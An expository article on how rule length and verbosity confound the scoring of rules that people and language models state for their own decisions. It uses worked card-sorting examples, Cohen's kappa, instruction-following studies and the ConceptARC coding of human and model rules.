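# Verbosity and length confounds when comparing human and model rule reports

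## What is compared when people and models state their rules

A rule report is a statement, in ordinary words, of the rule behind a series of decisions. Someone who has sorted a pile of cards may explain that the red ones went to the left, and a language model can give a similar explanation after sorting the same cards. Psychologists have studied such reports from people since at least the 1970s, and researchers have recently begun asking language models for them. In both cases, researchers want to know whether the person or model making the decisions can also describe how they are made.

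People and models are hard to compare on this point because their reports tend to come in different forms. People often answer in a few loose words, while models often give several exact conditions and an exception. If the models' decisions then conflict with their rules more often, the models may be worse at reporting how they decide, or their rules may just contain more conditions that a decision can violate. The second possibility is a length confound, which is a difference in scores that comes from how long or detailed the rules are rather than how well they fit the decisions.

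### The basic experiment

In the experiment, a person or model (the reporter) sees a series of items, such as drawings or strings of words, and makes a decision about each one, such as "in" or "out". The reporter then states the rule behind those decisions. A coder (a researcher, a computer program or a second language model) works out what the stated rule implies for each item and compares that with the reporter's decision.

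Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, compared the rules GPT-4 stated with the labels it gave. The items were short descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle". A hidden rule determined which objects belonged to a class, and GPT-4 had to infer that rule from the correct labels ("True" or "False") of earlier objects. At each new set of one to five objects, GPT-4 stated its current rule and labelled the set. The researchers turned the stated rules into computer code and ran it on the same objects. For the 34 hidden rules that combine features with words such as "and", "or" and "not", the code's labels matched GPT-4's 96.3% of the time.

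Loo and colleagues asked for the rule first and then the labels in the same reply. The model could therefore follow the rule it had just written, so some of the 96.3% agreement may come from following the rule rather than from knowledge of how it would have labelled the objects without stating one. Loo and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the rule and the labels come from one common representation, but the agreement doesn't exclude the other explanation. Asking for a rule may also have changed the labels. On the last quarter of the objects, GPT-4 labelled 98.7% correctly without the request and 93.4% with it, though each figure comes from a single pass. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) kept decisions and reports in separate conversations, so the models could not infer their reports from their earlier answers.

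### Correctness, faithfulness and application

A stated rule is correct if it matches the rule the experimenter had in mind. It is faithful if it agrees with the reporter's own decisions, whether or not it is correct. Application is the ability to use a supplied rule on new items. A study can measure any one of these without measuring the other two, and studies use the word "accuracy" for all three.

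The GPT-4 experiment shows that a stated rule can be faithful but incorrect. By the last set of objects, the model's rule was logically equivalent to the hidden rule in only 44.1% of the 34 cases. When the hidden rule was "circle and blue", for example, GPT-4 ended with "large and blue". That rule is wrong, but the report is faithful if the reporter really does sort by size and colour. The gap between correctness and faithfulness was wider for 78 harder rules, many of which depended on how an object related to the others in its set. GPT-4's final rule was never equivalent to the hidden one, yet in the sample of 16 rules that the researchers checked, its labels agreed with its stated rules 95.5% of the time.

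Some studies measure only correctness. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models look for the hidden rule behind triples of numbers, and a judging model answers yes or no to whether the announced rule and the true rule are the same. The judge doesn't see the decisions, so its answer doesn't measure faithfulness. Length can still affect the result, because the judge must answer no whenever one rule is broader or narrower than the other. A single unnecessary condition can make the judge reject an otherwise correct rule.

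Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, judged explanations by whether they were faithful, meaning that they accurately described the model's behaviour on a wide range of examples held back from training. Some of these examples were altered to catch out a model that had learned a slightly different rule. A rule that differed from the expected one still earned credit if it described the behaviour. In the reverse of the GPT-4 case, GPT-3, after further training, sorted short strings of words with over 90% accuracy under each of ten simple rules, but in 200 attempts it never stated a rule that closely matched what it was doing. This shows that a model can make good decisions and still give useless reports of its rules, but GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is no guide to current models.

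Sherburn and colleagues use an invented word to show a limit of checking stated rules against behaviour. A model that appears to look for "lizard" might be looking for "lizard" or "zyrpluk", and no test using only ordinary words would reveal the difference. Faithfulness in this sense means that a stated rule matches the model's decisions, which leaves open what process produced them.

The cleanest test of whether a reporter can apply a rule would be to give the reporter a rule someone else wrote and ask for decisions based on it. Most studies have only indirect evidence. For example, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of picture puzzles but produced the right answer for only 29.2%. A slip is a mistake in applying one clause of a rule to one item.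 Slips make faithfulness harder to measure, because a reporter who describes the rule perfectly and then overlooks a detail gets the same mark as one who misdescribes it.

### Two rules for one pile of cards

Two reporters might sort a pile of cards, each showing one coloured shape inside a border, into "in" and "out". One might give the rule as "the red ones" and the other as "red and round and large, unless the border is dotted".

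A clause is a condition or exception that a coder can check separately. The short rule has one clause and the long rule has four. A verdict is the answer the whole rule gives for a card. For a small red square with a plain border, the short rule gives "in" and the long rule gives "out". If both reporters put that card in, the one with the short rule has followed it, but the one with the long rule has committed a violation, which is a decision that conflicts with the verdict of the reporter's own stated rule. The card has both the wrong shape and the wrong size, but this counts as one violation because the decision conflicts with a single verdict, however many clauses the card fails.

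An item is undecided when the rule is too vague or incomplete to classify it. Adding clauses to a rule can settle some undecided items and make others undecided. A card between orange and red is undecided under the short rule if the coder can't tell whether it counts as red. The long rule may settle the same card, since it excludes small cards whatever their colour. But "large" has no fixed boundary, so a middle-sized red circle with a plain border may be undecided under the long rule but not under the short one.

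Coding turns a free-text rule into verdicts or categories that a researcher can score, and it requires judgement. For example, "unless the border is dotted" might only keep dotted cards out, or it might also let in dotted cards that are small and blue. The first reading is surely the natural one, but the coder still has to choose it. Coding instructions can also discard part of a rule. One version of the task in *Failing to Falsify* asks for two rules at once, labelled DAX and MED, and the judging model must take only the words between "DAX:" and the next comma, semicolon or full stop. This would remove the exception from "DAX: rising numbers, unless one is negative" before the comparison began, but would leave a report of just "rising numbers" intact.

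### Why length can distort the score in either direction

A reporter's decisions can contradict a long rule in more ways than a short one. Suppose both reporters sorted only by colour. "The red ones" then describes what they did, and each further clause in the long rule is a claim that their decisions may contradict. Even if the second reporter did use all four clauses, they had to apply each one to every card, and a tired or careless reporter will make a mistake somewhere. The number of violations depends on which cards are in the pile and how the clauses combine.

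Detail improves a long rule's score when it matches the reporter's decisions. If the second reporter did leave out the small cards and the squares, the long rule is the faithful one, and every small red square that stayed out would count as a violation of "the red ones." The worry is detail that a reporter adds because the question seems to call for a thorough answer.

A short rule can have the opposite problem and be too vague to be proved wrong. "The red ones" is fairly definite, but it is hard to name a card that would count against "the reddish ones, mostly". The coder must then decide how to score the undecided cards. Leaving them out means that only the easy cards are scored. Counting them as agreement rewards vagueness, and counting them as violations penalises people for speaking normally. None of these choices is neutral when one group of reporters produces far more undecided cards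 than the other.

Some evidence suggests that people state their rules tersely and models state theirs verbosely, but each study has to measure this. Loo and colleagues describe GPT-4's rules as verbose, even though they asked the model to explain its rule concisely. Piantadosi and colleagues, who ran the original version of the task with people in 2016, reported that people's descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be applying, but did not analyse the descriptions further.

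Exceptions are easy to find, though. For one puzzle that Beger and colleagues print, the human rule has 24 words, compared with 13 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 47 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (2025) includes models that imitate human explanations, and this imitation seems to have led them to mention fewer factors on some sets of questions and more on others. The wording of the request probably matters too. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of the safety policies that models state for themselves, told the models to describe their policies "precisely and specifically", which invites longer answers.

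Word count does not measure how many clauses in a rule matter. When the hidden rule was "small and blue", GPT-4 wrote "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)". The objects came in only those three shapes, so the extra words did not change which objects fit the rule.

### Which direct comparisons exist

The preprint *Worth the Weight* comes closest to a direct comparison, and it does not use free text. In it, 436 people and several language models chose between homes that differed on six attributes, then reported how much weight they had placed on each attribute. ChatGPT4o's reported weights reflected its choices significantly less well than people's did. Three more advanced models, ChatGPT5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least as accurate as people.

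Because people and models all report on the same six attributes, nobody gains or loses by writing more, which removes most of the length confound. The drawback is that the form determines which attributes are mentioned, so a person who would have named one attribute and stopped must supply figures for five others. The comparison also measures how well the reported weights reflect the choices overall, not how many decisions break a stated rule. It is good evidence against the idea that models are generally worse than people at reporting how they choose, but it doesn't show whether people or models keep more closely to a rule stated in their own words.

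Plunkett and colleagues also compared weights, but less directly. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on 5,000 example choices by 100 characters. Each character had five randomly drawn weights for things like the ceiling height of a flat. They then estimated the weights the models were using from a fresh set of choices and compared these with the weights the models reported. The correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect linear match, was .54 for the larger model and .50 for the smaller. It rose to .74 and .75 after training on examples of accurate reports. For models without the first round of training, the correlation was close to zero, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat does not explain the result.

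Plunkett and colleagues compared the trained models with a correlation of about .80 in people, the highest they knew of. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reported that figure in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, and also found that people reported on their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. The human and model correlations look close, but they come from separate experiments, and the models had been trained to make that kind of report. The results make it plausible that models can reach human accuracy on this sort of report, but don't establish much more.

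Existing studies of free-text rules each cover only part of the comparison between people and models. Beger and colleagues coded the correctness of rules from both people and models, but compared a rule with the reporter's own answer only for models. Loo and colleagues had no human rules to analyse, and *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* counts violations for four models without testing any people. No known experiment scores both people and models on violations of their own free-text rules while controlling for rule length.

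## One short rule and one long rule on the same sixteen objects

A constructed example can show how length alone would affect the scores. Suppose each card shows a shape that is red or blue, round or square, and large or small, inside a border that is plain or dotted. Four features with two values each make 16 cards. One reporter sorts by the rule "red", which fits eight cards, and the other sorts by "red, round, large and plain-bordered", which fits only one. The second rule is the long rule from the earlier pile of cards, with "unless the border is dotted" rewritten as a fourth condition.

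Both reporters state exactly the rule they use. Each time either reporter applies a clause to a card, they have a 5% chance of a slip that reverses the answer on that clause, such as counting a small card as large. Slips are independent of one another. The reporters differ only in how many clauses they apply, so any difference in their scores is a length confound.

### Most slips under the long rule do no harm

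Every slip on the short rule puts a card in the wrong pile, so that reporter's decisions violate the rule on 5% of cards, whichever cards are in the test.

The reporter with the long rule has a 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, chance of getting all four clauses right, and so makes at least one slip on 18.5% of cards. But if all 16 cards come up equally often, violations occur on only 2.3% of cards.

This is because failing any one clause keeps a card out. If the reporter mistakes a small blue square for a red one, its size and shape still keep it out. A card that should stay out goes in only if the reporter slips on every clause it fails and on none of the others. For a card that fails *j* clauses, the probability of this is 0.05ʲ × 0.95⁴⁻ʲ. But any slip on the one card that belongs in puts it out.

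| Clauses the card fails | Number of cards | Correct decision | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | in | 18.5% |
| 1 | 4 | out | 4.3% |
| 2 | 6 | out | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4 | out | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1 | out | under 0.001% |

The chance of a wrong decision under the long rule, averaged over the 16 cards, is 2.3%. In one pass through the pile, the reporter with the long rule applies 64 clauses and makes, on average, 3.2 slips and 0.37 wrong decisions. The reporter with the short rule averages 0.8 slips and 0.8 wrong decisions. The reporter with the long rule therefore looks more than twice as faithful on the raw violation rate, despite making four times as many slips.

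### The choice of cards can reverse the ranking

A researcher might not want a test in which the correct answer is "out" for 15 of every 16 cards. Suppose instead that half the test cards are members (cards that the rule puts in) and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining 15 kinds. The reporter with the long rule still gets 18.5% of the members and 1.2% of the non-members wrong, so the overall violation rate is now 9.9%, about twice the short rule's 5%.

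Neither reporter has changed. The two rules score the same when members make up about 22% of the test, and above that share the long rule looks worse. If the non-members all fail exactly one clause, as they might in a test designed to be hard, the long rule's violation rate rises from 9.9% to 11.4%.

Joining the same four clauses with "or" reverses the pattern. "Red or round or large or plain-bordered" includes every card except the small blue square with a dotted border. That card has an 18.5% chance of being misclassified, since a mistake on any clause lets it in, while most of the other 15 satisfy several clauses, any of which keeps them in. The overall error rates are the same as before, at 2.3% when all cards are equally frequent and 9.9% when half the cards shown are members.

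The "and" and "or" rules have different violation rates when the test set is unbalanced. If nine in ten cards are members, the rate is 16.8% for the "and" rule and 3.0% for the "or" rule. If nine in ten are non-members, the rates are reversed. A test set can therefore favour one group of reporters just because they tend to join their clauses differently.

Under some rules, a single slip always changes the verdict. Under "red or round, but not both", for example, the verdict is wrong whenever there is a slip on exactly one of the two clauses. This rule is short, but its violation rate is 9.5% on every card, more than four times that of the long "and" rule when all 16 cards are equally frequent. To predict the violation rate, one needs to know how the clauses combine and which cards are in the test, as well as how many clauses there are.

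### Correcting for agreement by chance

Part of the long rule's advantage in the equal-frequency test arises because "out" is nearly always the right answer under that rule. A reporter who put every card out without looking would violate the long rule on one card in 16 (6.25%) and the short rule on eight (50%).

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is a common correction for this problem. It was designed for two people who sort the same items into categories, but the two can equally be the stated rule and the reporter's decisions. The formula is

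κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate one would expect if the two sets of answers were unrelated but kept the same proportions of "in" and "out". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, so the reporter who never looks scores 0.

With all 16 cards equally frequent, the short rule and the reporter each put half the cards in. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 for "in" plus the same for "out", or 0.5. The observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.90.

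The long rule includes one card in 16. The reporter sometimes leaves out the right card but includes a wrong one equally often, and so also includes one in 16 on average. Chance agreement is therefore (1/16)² + (15/16)², or 0.883. Observed agreement is only slightly higher, at 0.977, and kappa is 0.80. The short rule had the worse violation rate on these cards but has the better kappa.

| Members in the test | Violations, "red" | Violations, long "and" rule | Kappa, "red" | Kappa, long "and" rule |
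|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 cards equally frequent | 5% | 2.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Half | 5% | 9.9% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Nine in ten | 5% | 16.8% | 0.76 | 0.46 |

A member here is a card that fits the rule being tested. Kappa does better than the violation rate in the first two tests, because it ranks the rules in the same order both times and the long rule's kappa stays at 0.80. But when nine cards in ten are members, the short rule's kappa falls to 0.76, although the reporter still gets 5% of cards wrong. Kappas are therefore not directly comparable between studies with different proportions of "in" and "out".

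Kappa also gives the two reporters different scores. A measure of faithfulness should score them equally here, because both describe their rules perfectly and slip at the same rate per clause. Kappa adjusts for the share of cards that go in, but a reporter with more clauses to apply still scores lower. Correcting for this would require estimating the slip rate for each clause, which takes more than a list of final decisions.

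### Slips and misreports

So far both reporters have told the truth about their rules. A misreport is a stated rule that differs from the one the reporter used. Suppose one reporter sorts by the long rule but says only "red", and another sorts by "red" but states the long rule. To isolate the effect of misreporting, suppose also that neither makes a sorting mistake.

Each reporter's decisions then conflict with the stated rule on 7 of the 16 cards (43.75%), which are the red cards that fail at least one of the other clauses. The reporter who said "red" excluded these cards even though the stated rule includes them, and the reporter who stated the long rule included them even though that rule excludes them. Kappa is 0.125 for both reporters. The conflict rate and kappa don't distinguish a reporter who left out three clauses from one who invented three, although the direction of the conflicts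 does. People who compress a detailed rule could get the same poor score as models that embellish a simple one.

Restoring the 5% slip rate raises each misreporter's violation rate only slightly, from 43.75% to 44.4%. A misreport of this size is easy to distinguish from carelessness, but smaller ones are harder. A reporter who uses all four clauses but forgets to mention the border will violate the reported rule, "red, round and large", on only one card, the large red circle with a dotted border. That is 6.25% of the pile, close to the 5% violation rate that an honest reporter with the short rule gets from slips alone.

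Showing each card several times would help distinguish an omitted clause from a slip. The reporter who forgot to mention the border will leave out the same dotted card nearly every time, while slips will vary from one showing to the next. The test also has to include the cards on which the two rules differ. If it contained only blue cards and the large red circle with a plain border, the long rule and "red" would agree on every card, and even the reporter who left out three clauses would look perfectly faithful.

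### How independent are slips?

The 18.5% figure assumes that slips are independent and that a clause is no harder to apply in a rule of four clauses than on its own. Tests that give models many instructions at once provide some evidence on both assumptions by comparing how often a model follows each instruction with how often it follows all of them. Following all of them is like getting every clause right on a card.

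Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave models writing tasks with one to ten instructions, such as a ban on commas or a minimum number of sentences, and used a program to check the results. With four instructions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed each one 94% of the time and all four 79% of the time. If success on each instruction were independent of the others, it would follow all four 0.94⁴, or 78%, of the time.

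However, GPT-4o's failure rate per instruction rose from 6% for instructions given alone to 10% in sets of four and 15% in sets of ten. When Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of instructions given alone, their predictions for ten instructions were wrong by 34 percentage points on average. Using success rates measured with all ten instructions present reduced the error to 2 points. If the slip rate in the card example rose to 10% under the long rule, violations would rise to 4.3% if all cards were equally frequent and 18.3% if half of them were members, so the reversal would remain and become much larger.

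An average can also hide one clause that fails almost every time. In the same study's programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed a 79-character line limit 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. On average it followed 80% of the six rules, but it followed all six only 1% of the time.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-5.5, on up to 12 constraints and concluded that failures are nearly independent. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation was much higher for constraints that depend on the same part of the answer, since a model that writes the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint on the sentence count.

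The totals suggest somewhat more clustering than that. With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Raising each model's success rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5%. Part of the gap is probably because some sets of constraints were easier than others and some models refused tasks. Raising the pooled 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, so an estimate based on a pooled rate can be far too low when the reporters differ widely in ability.

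Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, found more interference. Of 216 compatible pairs of instructions, about 12% failed together clearly more often than expected from each instruction's separate success rate. That figure is rough, since its reported interval is 4.6% to 11.6%. For instance, models never combined exactly five bullet points with a section headed "Assumptions", though doing so is possible. Some other pairs succeeded together more often than expected.

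These conflicts may have more to do with writing than with applying rules. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, objects that the instructions in such tests all apply to one text, so each can make the others harder to follow. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, models had to fit up to 500 given words into a business report. The best model included 68% of the 500, but some of the difficulty was in keeping the report coherent. Kutomanov instead asked GPT-4o mini to replace certain words in a meaningless text, where one replacement doesn't constrain any other. The model could handle 37 or 38 replacement rules before its success rate fell below 95%. The clauses in the card example are closer to this task, because a card's colour doesn't limit its shape, and four clauses seem easy to handle by comparison.

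The dependence that would matter most for the cards is a lapse of attention that affects several clauses at once. In the extreme case, a reporter would slip on all four clauses together on 5% of cards and on none of them otherwise. The long rule's violation rate would then be 0.6% when the cards are equally frequent and 2.7% when half of them are members. Both rates are below the short rule's 5%, so the reversal would disappear. All four of these studies tested only models, so they don't show whether people's slips cluster this way.

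## ConceptARC: coding human and model rules for the same puzzles

In the card example, each card clearly either fit or broke each rule. Real rules are harder to interpret, and one group's rules may be harder to interpret than another's. Beger and colleagues faced this problem when they coded free-text rules from people and three models for the same puzzles. They first posted the study in October 2025 as *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* and have since revised and retitled it.

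The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a collection that Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The collection has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside vs. outside". Each task has one rule and three test grids, so there are 480 puzzles but only 160 underlying rules.

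Moskvichev and colleagues recruited people online, showed them the grids as pictures and allowed three guesses. Beger and colleagues used only the first guesses, 73% of which were right. They gave the same puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both as pictures and as rows of numbers in which each number stood for a colour. When the models were given the numbers, used medium reasoning effort and could run Python code, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may write different rules.

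### Three categories of rule

The coders put each rule into one of three categories, which measure correctness by a demanding standard but don't measure faithfulness. An incorrect rule fails on the example pairs. A correct-unintended rule works on the examples but misses the idea the designers intended, and a correct-intended rule captures that idea.

One puzzle shows a shape on top of a patterned background, and the answer is the shape alone. One person's rule was to take the shape "imposed onto the background pattern" as the solution, and the coders rated this rule correct-intended. o3, working from the numbers, looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cropped the grid to the smallest rectangle containing that colour. This rule works on the examples but would fail if the shape reached the first row or column, and the coders rated it correct-unintended.

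Both ratings seem right, but o3's rule was exact enough to reveal its shortcut, and a vaguer rule can hide one. The person never says how to tell the shape from the background, so someone who had used o3's shortcut could have written the same sentence, and the coders would not have known.

An extra clause can also lower a rule's rating from correct-intended to correct-unintended. Beger and colleagues describe some of the models' correct-unintended rules as close to the intended idea but with an irrelevant association added.

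Length is only part of the explanation. For one puzzle with a repeating pattern, o3 wrote five numbered steps, just over 100 words, for deleting background cells and searching the rows for the shortest repeating unit. The procedure does isolate one copy of the pattern in each example, but even a shortened version would not express the idea of picking out an object.

More test grids could expose a hidden shortcut without relying on the wording of the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of three. The best model they tested got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A model that fails one of the ten grids may have used a shortcut or may have made a mistake applying the right rule, so this check doesn't replace reading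 the rules.

### How far the coders agreed

One team member classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed any disagreement or doubt until they reached a consensus. To measure agreement, four annotators independently classified 192 rules, one from each model and one from a person for each of 48 puzzles. Averaged over the six pairs of annotators, agreement was 84.8% and Cohen's kappa was 0.70. These figures imply that the annotators would have agreed about 49% of the time by chance.

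That is respectable for this kind of judgement. The concepts also seem easy to recognise, since an independent annotator matched 96.75% of the new puzzles from Mondorf and colleagues to the intended concept. But recognising a puzzle's concept is probably easier than judging whether someone's wording captures it.

Random disagreement on this scale is unlikely to produce a large gap between people and models, but a shared bias could. If all four annotators read loose human rules generously, they would agree with one another and err in the same direction, and kappa would not reveal the bias. Beger and colleagues report agreement for the 192 rules as a whole, only 48 of which came from people. Overall agreement could still be 84.8% if the annotators agreed on just 70% of the human rules and about 90% of the models' rules.

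A model's rule for a puzzle changes category between runs more often than annotators disagree about the category of a single rule. When Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, two runs of the same model produced rules in the same category only 66% to 71% of the time. The share of rules in each category stayed stable across runs, so these shares are more reliable than any single quoted rule.

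### Bounds for the rules that coders could not classify

About 7% of people's correct answers came with a correct-unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% of o3's. These figures were 8% and 28% in the earlier version of the study. But the coders could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers, because participants gave no rule, didn't answer the question, or wrote a rule too unclear to judge. On text input, o3 and Gemini had no unclassified rules for correct answers, and Claude had 1.1%.

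Let *b* be the share of rules that the coders classified as correct-unintended or incorrect, here called "bad" for short. Let *u* be the share they could not classify, and *q* the unknown proportion of unclassified rules that are really bad. The full share of bad rules is then

*b* + *qu*.

Since *q* is between 0 and 1, the full share is between *b* and *b* + *u*. Dropping the unclassified rules gives *b* / (1 − *u*), which amounts to assuming they are bad as often as the rest.

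| Reporter (correct answers; text input for models) | Unclassified rules all good | Unclassified rules dropped | Unclassified rules all bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.3% | 8.9% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.6% | 18.8% | 19.7% |
| o3 | 27.2% | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.6% | 27.6% | 27.6% |

The result for people depends heavily on how the unclassified rules are treated, while the results for the models hardly change. In the worst case, people do worse than Claude. They do about as well as o3 and Gemini, because the sampling error on o3's 363 rules is nearly 5 percentage points either way. People and Claude would do equally well if about 64% of the unclassified rules in each group were bad.

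The worst case is hard to believe because it assumes that people missed the intended idea all of the about 570 times they drew exactly the right grid but left no classifiable rule. Among the human rules that the coders could classify, 91% captured that idea. Participants who left the rule blank may simply have wanted to get on to the next puzzle.

The best case is too generous, because people who can't state a rule clearly may be less sure of it. A correct grid also doesn't prove that the rule behind it is good. *ARCANA* (2026), a study of similar puzzles with 1,659 human answers, reports a correlation of only 0.39 between giving a valid interpretation and producing the correct grid. Still, even if half of the unclassified rules were bad, more than five times the rate among the classified ones, the human figure would be 16.7%, below all three models. People's correct answers therefore probably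 do come with fewer bad rules, but the gap may be much smaller than the one between 7% and 27%.

Researchers can bound the effect of undecided items in the same way when they test faithfulness. Suppose a person's loose rule gives a verdict on 12 of the 16 cards, and the person's own decision conflicts with that verdict on one of them. The violation rate is 8.3% if the coder drops the four undecided cards, but it could be as low as 6.25% (1 in 16) or as high as 31.25% (5 in 16). If a model's exact rule gives a verdict on all 16 cards and conflicts with two of the model's decisions, its rate is 12.5%. Dropping the undecided cards makes the person look more faithful, but the model's rate falls between the person's bounds, so the data do not settle which is more faithful.

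Reporting both bounds shows this uncertainty. Narrowing them requires more information, such as the person's answer to a follow-up question about the undecided cards.

### Wrong answers came with no human rules

These bounds apply only to correct answers, because Moskvichev and colleagues collected no rules for wrong ones. The bounds leave out the 27% of first guesses that were wrong, where people were most likely to have misunderstood the puzzle, so the 7% figure is not the share of people who missed the intended idea.

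The same method gives bounds for all answers. People got 73% of answers right, and the coders found a correct-intended rule for 74% of those, so at least 54% of all their answers rested on the intended idea. If every missing or unclassified rule were also correct-intended, the share would be 95%. On text input, the range is 57% to 58% for o3, 57% to 64% for Claude and 46% to 48% for Gemini. On these bounds alone, people do better than Gemini but could be ahead of or behind o3 and Claude.

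The upper bound for people is too high, because a wrong answer often reflects a wrong idea. On text input, the models gave a correct-intended rule for only 6% (Gemini), 9% (o3) and 30% (Claude) of their wrong grids. The lower bound is too low, because people make drawing mistakes. *ARCANA* has a separate category for participants who expressed the intended rule but got one or two cells wrong. If people's wrong answers came with intended rules as often as Claude's did, their total would be at least 62%.

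Collecting the missing human rules would probably also increase the number of rules that can't be classified. On text input, Claude's rules were unclassified for 1.1% of correct answers and 13.4% of wrong ones, and o3 and Gemini show smaller increases.

People also saw pictures, while the models in this comparison saw numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people who saw numbers might take the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. When o3 saw pictures, 30% of its correct answers still came with bad rules, so the number format alone does not explain o3's gap with people. Claude and Gemini solved only 33 and 28 of the picture puzzles, too few to say much about either model.

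### Do the rules match the grids?

Beger and colleagues' measure of "rule–grid alignment" is the closest the study comes to testing faithfulness. A rule is aligned if it accurately describes the change in the reporter's own grid, whether or not that grid is correct. On text input, the coders found alignment in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The rates were similar when the models saw pictures.

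These percentages exclude unclear rules and missing or badly formatted grids. Excluding unclear rules makes little difference for o3, but the coders could not classify about 6.6% of Claude's rules across right and wrong answers. Counting those as misaligned would lower Claude's score to roughly 86%.

The study has no corresponding figure for people, so it doesn't show whether 92% to 98% is better or worse than human performance. Coders could still produce one for people's correct answers, but mismatches are probably rarest there. A person who knew the right rule but made a mistake while drawing would have a wrong grid, and Moskvichev and colleagues collected no rules for wrong grids.

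The prompt also asked for the rule before the grid, so the models could use their written rules when generating the grid, as GPT-4 could in Loo and colleagues' experiment. People presumably wrote their rules after solving the puzzle, since human rules exist only for solved puzzles. The order may matter less for reasoning models, which can work out both the rule and the grid before writing either.

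### Longer rules contain more listed words

Beger and colleagues also compared the vocabulary of the rules. They listed 12 words associated with objects, such as "shape" and "line", and 11 associated with the grid, such as "cell" and "row". For each list, they counted the rules that contained at least one of its words. People's rules were more likely than the models' to contain an object word and less likely to contain a grid word.

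This kind of count is sensitive to rule length. If every word in a rule had a 2% chance of being on the list, a 10-word rule would contain a listed word 18% of the time and a 40-word rule 55% of the time. The paper gives no average lengths for human or model rules, but someone could calculate them from its public data.

The quoted rules don't show a consistent difference in length. In the case mentioned earlier, the human rule is longer than Claude's. In the earlier version of the study, a human rule for removing the top and bottom shapes has 29 words, while o3's has 16 with text input and 27 with image input. For the shape on the patterned background, the human rule has 18 words and o3's has 37 with text input.

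The 29-word human rule states the change in only six words, "remove the topmost and bottom-most shapes". The other 23 words cover the scene, the instruction to copy the grid, and the fact that the middle shapes stay as they are. That last part is an inert clause, meaning it makes no difference to any answer, because the rule already specifies which shapes to remove.

Length alone cannot explain the vocabulary result. Longer rules would raise the models' share on both lists, but the models score lower on object words and higher on grid words. If the models' rules are longer on average, the measured difference is too small for object words and too large for grid words. Input format is a more serious alternative explanation, because people looking at coloured shapes are likely to write about shapes, while a model reading rows of numbers is likely to write about rows.

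The study has a separate word list for each of the 16 concepts, and people used listed words more often for 13 of them. A long rule can match some of these lists by accident more easily than others. The list for "inside vs. outside" includes "in" and "out", and a long rule can hardly avoid "in". Counting listed words per hundred words of text would remove much of this effect. Beger and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because choosing the words took some judgement.

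The number of attempts creates a similar problem when counting the puzzles for which anyone found the intended rule, since more attempts give more chances of success, as more words give more chances of a match. At least one person found the rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles, compared with 412 for o3 on text input. The human data include about six correct answers per puzzle, and o3 had attempts from several settings.

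### Would an automated judge treat long and short rules alike?

For the main results, Beger and colleagues coded 5,760 model answers and roughly 3,000 human ones by hand. They tried using a language model to save labour, but its coding was not good enough to use.

Verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers whether or not they are better, could affect how a language model codes rules. *Semantic Similarity of LLM Explanations in Software Engineering Tasks* (Andersson and Wang, 2026) cites Zheng and colleagues, who found this bias in language models used as judges. It also cites evidence that such judges prefer their own outputs, which would matter if a model coded both its own rules and people's. But this evidence concerns judgements of quality. A judge that prefers the longer of two answers might still classify a long rule correctly if given a definition of each category.

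Andersson and Wang limited differences in length but did not test for verbosity bias. Their early explanations of code and software requirements were often long and repetitive, so they set a range of 135–150 words for code and 100–120 for requirements. They also asked about separate qualities, including completeness and conciseness. Claude Opus 4.7 and the 20 people in their survey did not always agree, but this is weak evidence about judges in general because the comparison, part of a master's thesis, covered only 12 pairs of explanations.

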